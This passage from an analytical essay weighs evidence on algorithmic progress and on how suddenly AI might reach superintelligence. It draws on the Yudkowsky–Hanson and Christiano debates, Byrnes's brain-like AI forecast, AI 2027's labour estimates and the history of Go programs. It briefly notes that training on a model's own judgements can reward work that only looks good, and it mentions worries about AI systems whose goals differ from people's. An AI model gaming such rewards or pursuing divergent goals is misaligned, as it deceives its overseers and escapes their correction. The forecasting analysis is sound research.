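From 2012 to 2023, the total improvement was 6,930-fold, about a third of the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same period. Scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to only about 9 percent a year.

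### How one change can look like steady progress

The experiments produced a curve for each type of network, of the form

L − 1.9 = k / C^α

where C is training compute, k is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could get below on this text. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the exponents were equal, the transformer would save the same factor at every scale. Because its exponent is larger, its advantage keeps growing.

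Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to this transformer in year 0. They then never change the design again, but increase training compute tenfold every two years. The two curves give the compute an LSTM would need to match each new model:

| Year | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the year-0 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 91 | 1 |
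| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 | 1 |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 | 1 |
| 6 | 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 1 |
| 8 | 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1 |
| 10 | 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 1 |

Efficiency improves by 56 percent a year for a decade when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the first transformer, and nobody has invented anything since year 0. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain over the LSTM would have stayed at 91.

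*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same comparison for the real history. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold, and the transformer still accounts for most of it.

It is uncertain how much this effect inflated the eight-month estimate. Ho and colleagues' data include transformers of many sizes from different years, so their formula could in principle show if later transformers were no better than earlier ones at equal compute. But later models also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of time and scale hard to separate.

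The experiments also leave a lot of room for error. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results at 10²³ means extrapolating across about six orders of magnitude. A later version of the paper lowers the total gain by 2023 to 3,360-fold, and changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have spent far less effort on training large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all these variations.

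### Byrnes's tenfold estimate

Byrnes drew heavily on these experiments in February 2026. He guessed that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 had raised the compute efficiency of training less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year, beyond what a transformer with well-chosen settings provides. He attributed a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The features that Gundlach and colleagues tested contributed a factor of less than 1.5, and he allowed another factor of 2 for techniques they had not covered.

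He first guessed a factor of 3 to 5, but raised it after readers pointed out what was missing. One of them listed fifteen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. Gundlach replied that the paper covered only innovations up to mid-2023, which excluded some of the most important ones.

Byrnes separates out engineering that makes the same arithmetic run faster. This work can save a lot of money, but it can't produce exponential gains indefinitely, because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip's speed. A reader's figures support him, showing no strong upward trend between 2019 and 2025 in the share of top chip speed that large training runs reached. Engineers were mostly working to keep that share from falling as clusters grew.

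Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model. If he is right, which he calls "a big 'if'", he thinks the history favours the early-limit view, though he does not regard it as very strong evidence. Image recognition, which he had not checked, fits the long-tail view better, because the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, mostly after ResNet.

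A measurement published a month later suggests his figure may be too low, at least for small models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, the volunteer contest that supplied many of nanochat's improvements. The target loss, the model size (about 124 million parameters), the text and the eight GPUs stay the same, so better data and newer chips can't explain the gains. From 2019 to 2026, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. In the contest for a somewhat larger model, most records beat the previous one by only a modest factor, as the long-tail view predicts.

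The speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, but the earlier experiments predicted only 2.9-fold. The follow-up concludes that the original paper probably missed some innovations, although some speedrun tricks work only on small models. If the true figure lies between Byrnes's 10 and the speedrun's 30, the early transformers were already much closer to 2026 methods than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests. They were not at a limit, however, since progress in the speedrun has recently accelerated and, according to the follow-up, further gains of several orders of magnitude are possible.

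### Gains outside the core algorithm

**Data quality.** *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, argues that better training text explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) reports an experiment that supports this claim. The researchers trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

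At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest training text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, not the 44-fold expected if the two savings multiplied. The researchers expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible.

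Byrnes's version of the early-limit view treats the available data as fixed, so these gains don't contradict it. But a new paradigm that depended on carefully prepared data would still be delayed while its developers collected and filtered that data.

Early transformers needed too much memory to process long documents efficiently. In 2019 a new form of attention reduced memory use but made the model less accurate, and later designs recovered most of the accuracy. A model that can read a whole book or a large program can do tasks that were impractical for the original design, however much it was trained. Byrnes considers this work on long context very important but could not express its benefit as a saving in compute.

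Epoch AI found in August 2025 that reasoning models improved performance on some benchmarks as much as the transformer did. On mathematics and science tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as ordinary models would from ten times the training compute. Byrnes puts reasoning in a separate category because it gives models new abilities and the efficiency estimates he was disputing did not cover it. One reader objected that reasoning training is also an efficiency gain, since a small model with it can match a larger model without it.

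Reasoning models rely on finished language models, which suggests that they belong to the transformer paradigm. If they do, a very large improvement arrived seven years after the paradigm's first success, which is strong evidence that improvements don't soon run out. If reasoning models are instead counted as a new paradigm, improvements within a paradigm may still run out early, but only in the sense that researchers soon exhaust one narrow way of training a model.

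**Unpublished laboratory work.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that such figures count some hardware gains twice. For example, a company that buys more chips might go from using 60 percent of their maximum speed to using 40 percent, then get back to 60 through better programming. The company could record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see only more chips running as efficiently as before.

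Outsiders can partly test for secret methods by comparing how efficiently companies use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much compute each developer needed for a given score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Efficiency also varied about 40-fold between models from the same company, so a company's methods explain only part of the differences.

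Among the highest-scoring models, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Secret algorithms are therefore unlikely to be the main reason leading models improved up to early 2025, although they may have made smaller models much cheaper. The study can't separate the effect of algorithms from that of private data or of training on a larger model's answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns that companies could help resolve.

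### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of improvement range from 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
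| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm only (a guess) | 2018–2026 | 1.3 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Same loss, with model size and text fixed | 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Easy tests, with compute fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss at the growing scale of leading models | 2012–2023 | 2.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training needed to reach GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
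| Ho and colleagues | Loss across published models | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, counting only progress shared by all developers | 2023–2024 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including data and reasoning (a guess) | Early 2026 | 10 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Catching up with an existing level of ability | Recent models | 16 to 60 |

Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. But someone first had to train the teacher, so distillation is weak evidence of how fast the best models can improve.

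The guess of tenfold a year comes from an essay for Epoch AI by Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, who gave a range of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho thinks changes in design could not explain a gain that large, and he credits a mixture of better data and scale-dependent improvements. He thinks data probably matters more for recent progress, because models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

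Forethought argues that scale may matter even more than the experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but other studies estimate a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP or a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both estimates the gain grows with compute. This could mean that progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing. It could also mean that researchers will use larger computers to find improvements nobody can detect today, which would make the past rate of progress a poor guide to the future.

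Scale-dependent improvements are also easier to notice in larger experiments, so a small team could miss some of them. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed can do the 10¹⁸ FLOP of the year-0 transformer in about five minutes, and would need about eight hours to train the matching LSTM. A small company today could therefore discover an advantage like the transformer's, but the same GPUs would take about ten years to test an improvement that appeared only above 10²⁴ FLOP.

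## Do the cases support a sudden takeoff after one key insight?

The fast cases support part of this forecast by showing that a small group with the right method can overtake decades of earlier work in about two years. They are much weaker evidence about whether a general intelligence would develop the way a Go program did. That question is the main disagreement about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from seeming unimportant to being superintelligent.

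### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the economist Robin Hanson began debating in 2008 whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to take a single system far past human ability in weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AI firms to improve together, trading tools and knowledge as firms in other industries do.

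In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side against Hanson. DeepMind had left out centuries of Go theory and got a stronger player, although Hanson had treated accumulated human knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead with a fairly simple network, without buying specialised parts from other firms. In two years, Go programs had gone from no match for professionals to far beyond them without any AI system redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had expected self-improvement to drive a sudden takeoff, but he concluded that rapid gains could come without it. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo improving so fast.

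Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at narrow jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, but it gave little indication of how many others a general intelligence would need. Programmers solve most real problems by combining simple tools, often in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main task. Hanson expected the same of a machine that could do most of the work in the economy. He thought the best evidence would come from systems that are already strong and broad, such as the human brain.

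AlphaGo Zero showed that a large body of human knowledge can become unnecessary very quickly, but it played only one game, so it could not show how many tools a general AI would need. DeepMind was also less isolated than Yudkowsky's account suggests. The program's network used residual connections developed at Microsoft, and other groups soon reproduced the program from its published papers.

Evidence from later language models supports each side on different points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review from the time of GPT-4, compares what they said between 2008 and 2013 with what happened afterwards. It favours Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware. Developers instead got many of their gains by using vastly more compute.

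The review also leans towards Hanson's view on human knowledge, though less firmly, because language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Google's PaLM 2 paper lists more authors under data than under network design. Hanson also predicted that AI designs would converge, making improvements easy to share, and most of the field has since adopted the transformer.

Yudkowsky did better on other points. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, while Yudkowsky dismissed it, and today's leading models work without it. A single, fairly simple network can also handle translation, programming and conversation. Yudkowsky later claimed this generality as a success for his view, but the review found no clear prediction of it in the original debate.

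Reasoning models, which came after the review, can go beyond imitation by learning from checked answers. But they start from a model trained on human text, much as the original AlphaGo started from human games. No leading language model has yet learned without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did.

### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different method, closer to how the human brain works, eventually will. His forecast does not require AI to improve itself. His argument has four premises.

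1. Intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome. This one design evolved on the savannah and went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.
2. A system with this core learns by working things out, without imitating people. Imitation gives language models a lot of ability quickly, but it is unclear how to take them far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to climb to human level by itself, and Byrnes expects whatever got it there to take it further.
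3. Training takes very little computing power, at least 1,000 times less than language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² or less. Byrnes thinks a single gaming GPU might do, but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.
4. No slow bottleneck separates a system that is clearly useful from a superintelligent one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 papers about the brain.

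Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess, but the premises explain why it is so low. If the core is simple, few parts are missing by the time the system does anything impressive. If a training run takes two weeks, a team can do about 50 in a row in two years, and many more in parallel because each is cheap. And if the system does not rely on imitation, the team does not need a second research programme to get past human level. Fifteen people working for two years would supply the full 30 person-years. The figure falls to zero if a run that has just become impressive only needs to continue.

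### How much labour does *AI 2027* assume?

Byrnes contrasts his guess with the millions of person-years that he attributes to *AI 2027*. The scenario's numbers support that total. In March 2027, its fictional company runs AI systems equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast as a person, or 1.5 million person-years of labour per year. By September, it has 300,000 AI researchers thinking about 50 times as fast as humans, or 15 million person-years per year. Six months at the first rate and three at the second, ending when superintelligence arrives in December, would total about 4.5 million person-years.

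But the company has far more labour available than it can use well. The March workforce speeds up progress in algorithms only fourfold, and the September workforce about fiftyfold, mainly because the company lacks the computing power to test all its ideas. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers would need for the same steps without AI help, assuming a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of hardware.

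| Step | Humans alone, median | 80 percent interval | Time in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of no gap | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 months |
| Superhuman to "superintelligent" AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 3 months |
| "Superintelligent" AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 1 month |

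The medians add up to 118 years. With an assumed 1,000 researchers, a company would need 118,000 person-years for the work, or about 6,200 if each step took only as long as the low end of its interval. So "millions" overstates the human labour the forecast implies, but even the low total is 200 times Byrnes's upper figure.

Both forecasts are fast, but for different reasons. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the remaining research is very hard and that AI systems will do an enormous amount of it, while Byrnes assumes that research is easy once someone has found the right method. Their intervals also show how little anyone knows about the last step. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did.

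### Would a simple core be quick to refine?

Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved when he wrote, as a reminder that an elegant proof can still take a very long time to find. Levent Alpöge and the language model Claude proved it in November 2026. Their proof weakens Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain everyday research tools, like search engines or programming libraries, but it does not count against the idea that intelligence has a simple core.

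In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt accepted that an important method can have a simple core. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but they took many years of research to develop. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

Byrnes later looked into how language models had improved and concluded that the long series of refinements came mostly from their dependence on data and compute, which he argued a brain-like system would not share. His conclusion depends on the premise that such a system would need little compute. We cannot test that premise against the history of language models, because every leading model has needed large amounts of data and compute.

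Another commenter suggested that the brain might rely on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small changes that each have to help the animal, so each innovation should have been useful before the rest existed. A machine with only some of them should therefore also be useful. It might match an unskilled worker, or do expert work at enormous cost. Researchers would then have to find the remaining innovations one at a time, and each could be hard to find.

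The same commenter pointed out that one innovation might matter far more than the others, which would weaken this argument. Another participant compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Inventors built a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies the finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Rats might also have all the basic innovations already. In that case, evolution spent the time between rats and humans on matters such as blood supply, while an engineer could just enlarge the network.

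Byrnes replied that an incomplete system would not impress anyone, so the count of person-years would not have started. Suppose there are 20 innovations and each takes five person-years to find. If the system first becomes impressive with 18 of them, ten person-years of work remain, compared with 50 if it becomes impressive with ten. The remaining work fits within Byrnes's 30 person-years only if the system needs at least 14 innovations before it can do anything that language models could not already do. The commenter saw no reason to expect it to need that many.

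Experiments on finished systems suggest that removing parts usually reduces ability gradually. AlphaGo without its value network was still well above the best earlier commercial program, and many parts of AlphaFold 2 each contributed some accuracy. But these tests removed one part at a time from a complete design, while the steam-engine example involves a design still missing several parts.

### Christiano and the missing ingredient

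In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. He argued that people will build a slightly worse AI before they build an extremely intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one will already transform the world. As a test of this view, he predicted that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

Byrnes uses Christiano's reasoning to raise an objection to his own forecast. If an early brain-like system lacked some ingredient of human intelligence, its developers could compensate by making it larger, running it faster or using many copies. The system would then become useful earlier, and the developers would already have used up some of the advantages that Byrnes expects to produce a leap once AI reaches human level.

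Byrnes answers that this can't be true of every ingredient. For progress to be slow, at least one ingredient must be hard to supply. Impressive work must also be possible without it, while superintelligence must stay out of reach through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of anything that fits.

In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability. He said that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower aeroplanes, and that no currency based on all but one of Bitcoin's ideas did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year earlier. He also argued that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

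Christiano had already considered chimpanzees in his essay. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, he argued, so usefulness for science or industry could stay near zero and then shoot up as a side effect. Engineers try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point of the example, that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a huge range of new skills at once.

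The AI cases differ in how useful a partial version of the final system was. The move-predicting networks of 2014 had one of AlphaGo's main components but still lost to ordinary Go programs, so they had little competitive value. GPT-1 and GPT-2, by contrast, were weaker versions of GPT-3, and each could do more than the model before it.

### Big computers and early versions

Greenblatt proposed computational efficiency as the kind of bottleneck that Byrnes could not think of. The first version of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match the best experts. Making it as efficient as the brain could take years, and meanwhile its developers would be limited by how quickly they could get more chips.

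Under Byrnes's low estimate, a method 1,000 times less efficient would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4's training run. One commenter put a human lifetime of thinking at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 to run on rented hardware in 2025. A thousand times that much compute would cost about $200 million. A large AI company could afford either of these larger runs, so it could train an inefficient version long before anyone could train an efficient one on a few chips.

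Greenblatt therefore expects someone with a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before superintelligence could fit on a gaming GPU. This would require a company willing to spend that much on an unproven method. Developers took three years to go from the first transformer to a model of GPT-3's size, although Google already had suitable hardware. If companies ignored the new method, its inventors might have to make it efficient before they could make it impressive, which is the order Byrnes expects.

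Byrnes offers AlphaZero as an analogy for learning without imitation, but its training fits poorly with his compute premise. AlphaZero, the best-known machine that learned without human examples, used about 5 × 10²² FLOP to learn Go from scratch, more than twice what Byrnes allows for a general human-level intelligence. This does not refute him, because he bases his estimate on the brain and later Go programs were much more efficient.

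Greenblatt also doubts that a trivial amount of extra training would take an AI from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best humans. He places a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's skill curve that crossing this gap would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI at the level of top humans, he expects a smaller gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. If that rate applied to the whole gap, crossing it would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

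Byrnes thinks it plausible that ten H100s could train a system to the level of a skilled human in two weeks. If so, training one to strongly superhuman ability in the same time would take 300 to 3,000 H100s at the rate Greenblatt inferred from Go, and about 380,000 at his slower rate. A small company could rent 300 H100s, but only the largest companies could supply 380,000. Better algorithms would reduce these numbers, and Byrnes also expects gains from higher speed and from copies that share what they learn.

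### Can developers mix in imitation?

Byrnes's view that usefulness and superintelligence are close together depends on the new system not imitating people. Greenblatt objected that developers can combine imitation with other kinds of learning in almost any paradigm. Even if human brains imitate little, a developer could modify a brain-like method to learn from vast amounts of human work, because that would bring useful results sooner. The system would then be helpful but not superhuman for a long time.

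Byrnes thinks imitating humans would get in the way of learning. He imagines a student, Alice, with a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever her friend Bob says in a given situation. When Bob says something she doesn't understand, she repeats it instead of asking what he means, so she learns less. Byrnes distinguishes this from predicting what Bob would say, which he agrees helps. Greenblatt answered that progress will be smoother if human data helps a system through the range of human ability, whether by imitation or prediction.

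The history of Go programs supports Greenblatt on this point. The first AlphaGo, which learned from human games, played at professional level two years before AlphaGo Zero reached that level without them. But in DeepMind's comparison, the self-taught network overtook the one trained on human moves within a day, so imitating humans may help only briefly once a better way of learning exists.

Byrnes suggested an imperfect analogy, in which language models correspond to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs were already good players, so the analogy implies that language models would automate a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrived. The new paradigm would then take a year or two and vast computing power to pass the best humans. That is still fast, but it is very different from a scenario in which a few people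 with a few chips surprise an unprepared world.

### How large a jump was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a break with past progress, but Christiano thought the break was smaller than it looked. In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, or roughly 230 Elo points of playing strength. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, but about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play, so this version was close to the trend.

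AlphaGo Zero was another eight stones or so stronger, and Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule. He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and the earlier trend was about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

This had taken about five years, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating differences, which left seven to nine years. His final best guess was about ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

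Yudkowsky distrusted measuring in stones, because someone who already knows the outcome can search for a scale that makes it look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. A reader quoted by Astral Codex Ten raised a concern similar to Yudkowsky's, that a chart of Go ratings kept inside DeepMind might well look continuous even if the change seemed sudden to everyone else.

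Even by Christiano's estimate, a decade's worth of expected progress arrived early. He explained that a well-funded team could advance quickly because few people had worked on Go programs and there was little money in them. He thought large jumps become rarer as a technology becomes valuable, because many more people are already looking for improvements. The first aeroplanes were a striking innovation but needed years of further work before they mattered much economically. He regarded the atomic bomb as close to the limit of how suddenly a technology can have a large effect, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars.

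This explanation gives Byrnes some support, since he expects the next paradigm to come from a neglected field, as AlphaGo did. But Go was neglected partly because winning at it was worth little. For Byrnes's prediction to hold, a method would have to stay neglected until shortly before it became the most valuable technology in the world. Christiano thinks small ideas rarely have large effects without a lot of further work, and that more people do that work when the rewards are larger. He did accept that he would be wrong about speed, and takeoff would be extremely fast, if AI's ability to improve AI advanced the way AlphaZero did.

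### What carries over from Go

Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly with almost no computation per move. Every game ends with a clear winner, and a program that plays itself always has an equal opponent. These conditions let AlphaGo Zero play far more games in three days than a person could play in a lifetime.

Mathematics has some of the same advantages, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. Most work lacks these advantages. Byrnes's example of general intelligence is an AI that founds a company and builds it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help. If it takes five years to find out whether a business plan worked, a system can't learn from even one complete attempt within Byrnes's two years. A simulation would be faster, but the system would learn the wrong lessons wherever the simulation misrepresented customers or competitors.

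Yudkowsky conceded in 2017 that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that humans had still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He wrote that people who assume the rest of the world is much harder to learn should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it. He also noted that humans pick up practical knowledge from one another fairly quickly, so a machine might too.

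Byrnes gives a similar answer. He expects a superintelligence to learn new subjects very quickly, for example by spending a day reading about cryptocurrency and experimenting with the code, rather than to know everything from the start. People can start successful companies after very few attempts, so it must be possible to learn this kind of task without millions of trials. But AlphaGo Zero is poor evidence that machines will soon do so, because it succeeded through an enormous amount of practice and Byrnes's system would have to learn from very little.

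The scenario in *AI 2027* extends AlphaGo Zero's training method to research and other work. Its AI systems use extra computation to find a better answer, then learn to produce that answer directly. This already works for mathematics and code with checkable answers. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 models can also judge more subjective work well enough to learn from their own judgements. If those judgements are poor, the training will reward work that only looks good, just as bad value estimates can make a Go program's search choose worse moves.

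### Fast maturation and superintelligence

A method can mature within three years without becoming generally intelligent. ResNet was the mature form of its method, but it could only recognise images. AlphaGo Zero far surpassed every human player, but only at Go. The maturation times in this history are therefore evidence of how quickly a new method might reach its strongest form, but not of how strong that form will be.

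The forecast needs both to be true:

P(sudden takeoff) = P(mature form is superintelligent) × P(it matures within two years, if so)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promising new method has a 5 percent chance of leading to superintelligence and, if it does, a 60 percent chance of getting there within two years. The chance of a sudden takeoff from that method is then 3 percent. Even if the fast cases proved that any method leading to superintelligence gets there within two years, that chance would rise only to 5 percent.

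Byrnes bases his case for superintelligence mainly on the brain. He argues that the brain is a physical system that produces human intelligence, and that a machine version could have more neurons, run faster and share knowledge between copies. Greenblatt agrees that AI could become much more capable than humans. They disagree about how much work it would take to get from the first impressive version to one that capable.

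Neither Go nor language models can settle this question. AlphaGo went from beating a minor professional to beating one of the world's best players in five months, but it played only Go. Language models were doing impressive general work by 2020, but they were still not superintelligent in December 2026, after more than six years of further development. Byrnes attributes this to their reliance on imitation, and no general system that learns without imitation is yet advanced enough to test his explanation.

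A slow takeoff could also end in superintelligence. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, told Yudkowsky that he worries more about AI than about bioengineering because people could easily create competitors whose goals differ from their own. He said this danger does not depend on the speed of takeoff.

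## Would outsiders notice a new paradigm before it matured?

In the main cases, the ingredients of each breakthrough were public months or years beforehand, but few outsiders could tell how much they would achieve. Once a system appeared, rivals took four months to about two years to match it. Go is the easiest case to check because people had made dated forecasts about it for decades.

### Forecasts before AlphaGo

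David Levy, a chess master, correctly predicted that a program would first beat the world chess champion in 1997, but his forecast for Go was less accurate. In *The Games Computers Play*, written for HuffPost UK a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, he admitted that he had long expected a program to reach world-champion level at Go in about 2035. Levy had reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress because they needed knowledge that experts couldn't put into words. Strong Go players often can't explain why a position is good, and say only that one side has "better shape". AlphaGo got around this by learning from the games themselves.

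Specialists in computer Go also expected progress to come from existing methods. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) reported that Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, though progress had slowed in recent years. They thought programs would "eventually" match the best humans through refinements to tree search, and they did not mention neural networks. They also wrote that nobody had found a truly successful way for a program to learn any game from its rules alone. AlphaZero learned three games that way three and a half years later.

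Extrapolating the trend could have given a better forecast. After AlphaGo's success, a commenter on *June 2012*, an online post about failed Go forecasts, calculated that the program Zen had been less than five stones weaker than the best humans in 2012. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year, so on that trend they would have caught up by about 2017. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar trend in 2014 and estimated that catching up would take about ten years. He may have measured the gap in ranks instead of stones, which would make it look larger because professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones.

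| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When computers would beat top players |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | One person in an audience of computer scientists | In less than 10 years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone | Perhaps 10 years |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | About 10 years |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | "Eventually" |
| Before 2016 | David Levy | About 2035 |

The 2012 forecast comes from a show of hands at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, where 33 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were due to attend. It is weaker evidence than it sounds because the moderator counted down from 90 years in steps of ten, and some people may have raised their hands at "10 years" to mean "within 10 years". Many never raised their hands. The computer-chess pioneer Ken Thompson had also just told the audience how over-optimistic earlier forecasts about chess had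 been.

### What people could see in 2014 and 2015

The clearest sign was the pair of move-predicting networks that DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh trained in the winter of 2014–15. Some amateurs understood what might come next. *Go and AI*, an undated forum post by Codexus apparently written before AlphaGo's announcement, mentioned recent claims that computers would beat humans at Go within a few years and identified deep learning as the new ingredient. The post noted that predicting moves would not be enough to beat existing programs, but someone could combine it with those programs' search method. AlphaGo did this and added a value network.

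Large companies were also interested. Google owned DeepMind, and Facebook was working on its own Go program by late 2015. But outsiders could not tell from this how strong a program combining neural networks with search would be. The published networks still lost most of their games to ordinary Go programs, while AlphaGo turned out to be far stronger than any of those programs.

### The secret match

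DeepMind's program beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but the company kept the result secret for nearly four months, until *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced it on 27 January 2016. In the meantime, outsiders were still trying to predict something that had already happened.

One of them was a user of the forecasting site Metaculus. On 22 December, Adrian (2015) posted *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, inviting other users to estimate the chance of a win at Go. By later accounts the estimate was around 20 percent before DeepMind's announcement and 90 percent when the question closed on 1 March. The low early figure was not unreasonable, since even someone who expected a breakthrough soon might have doubted that it would come in 2016.

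On the day of the AlphaGo announcement, Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) quoted the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, who said that many experts had not expected such a result within a decade. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that some experts thought Lee Sedol might still win the next match. On the eve of that match in March, two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of winning.

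### AlexNet and GPT-2

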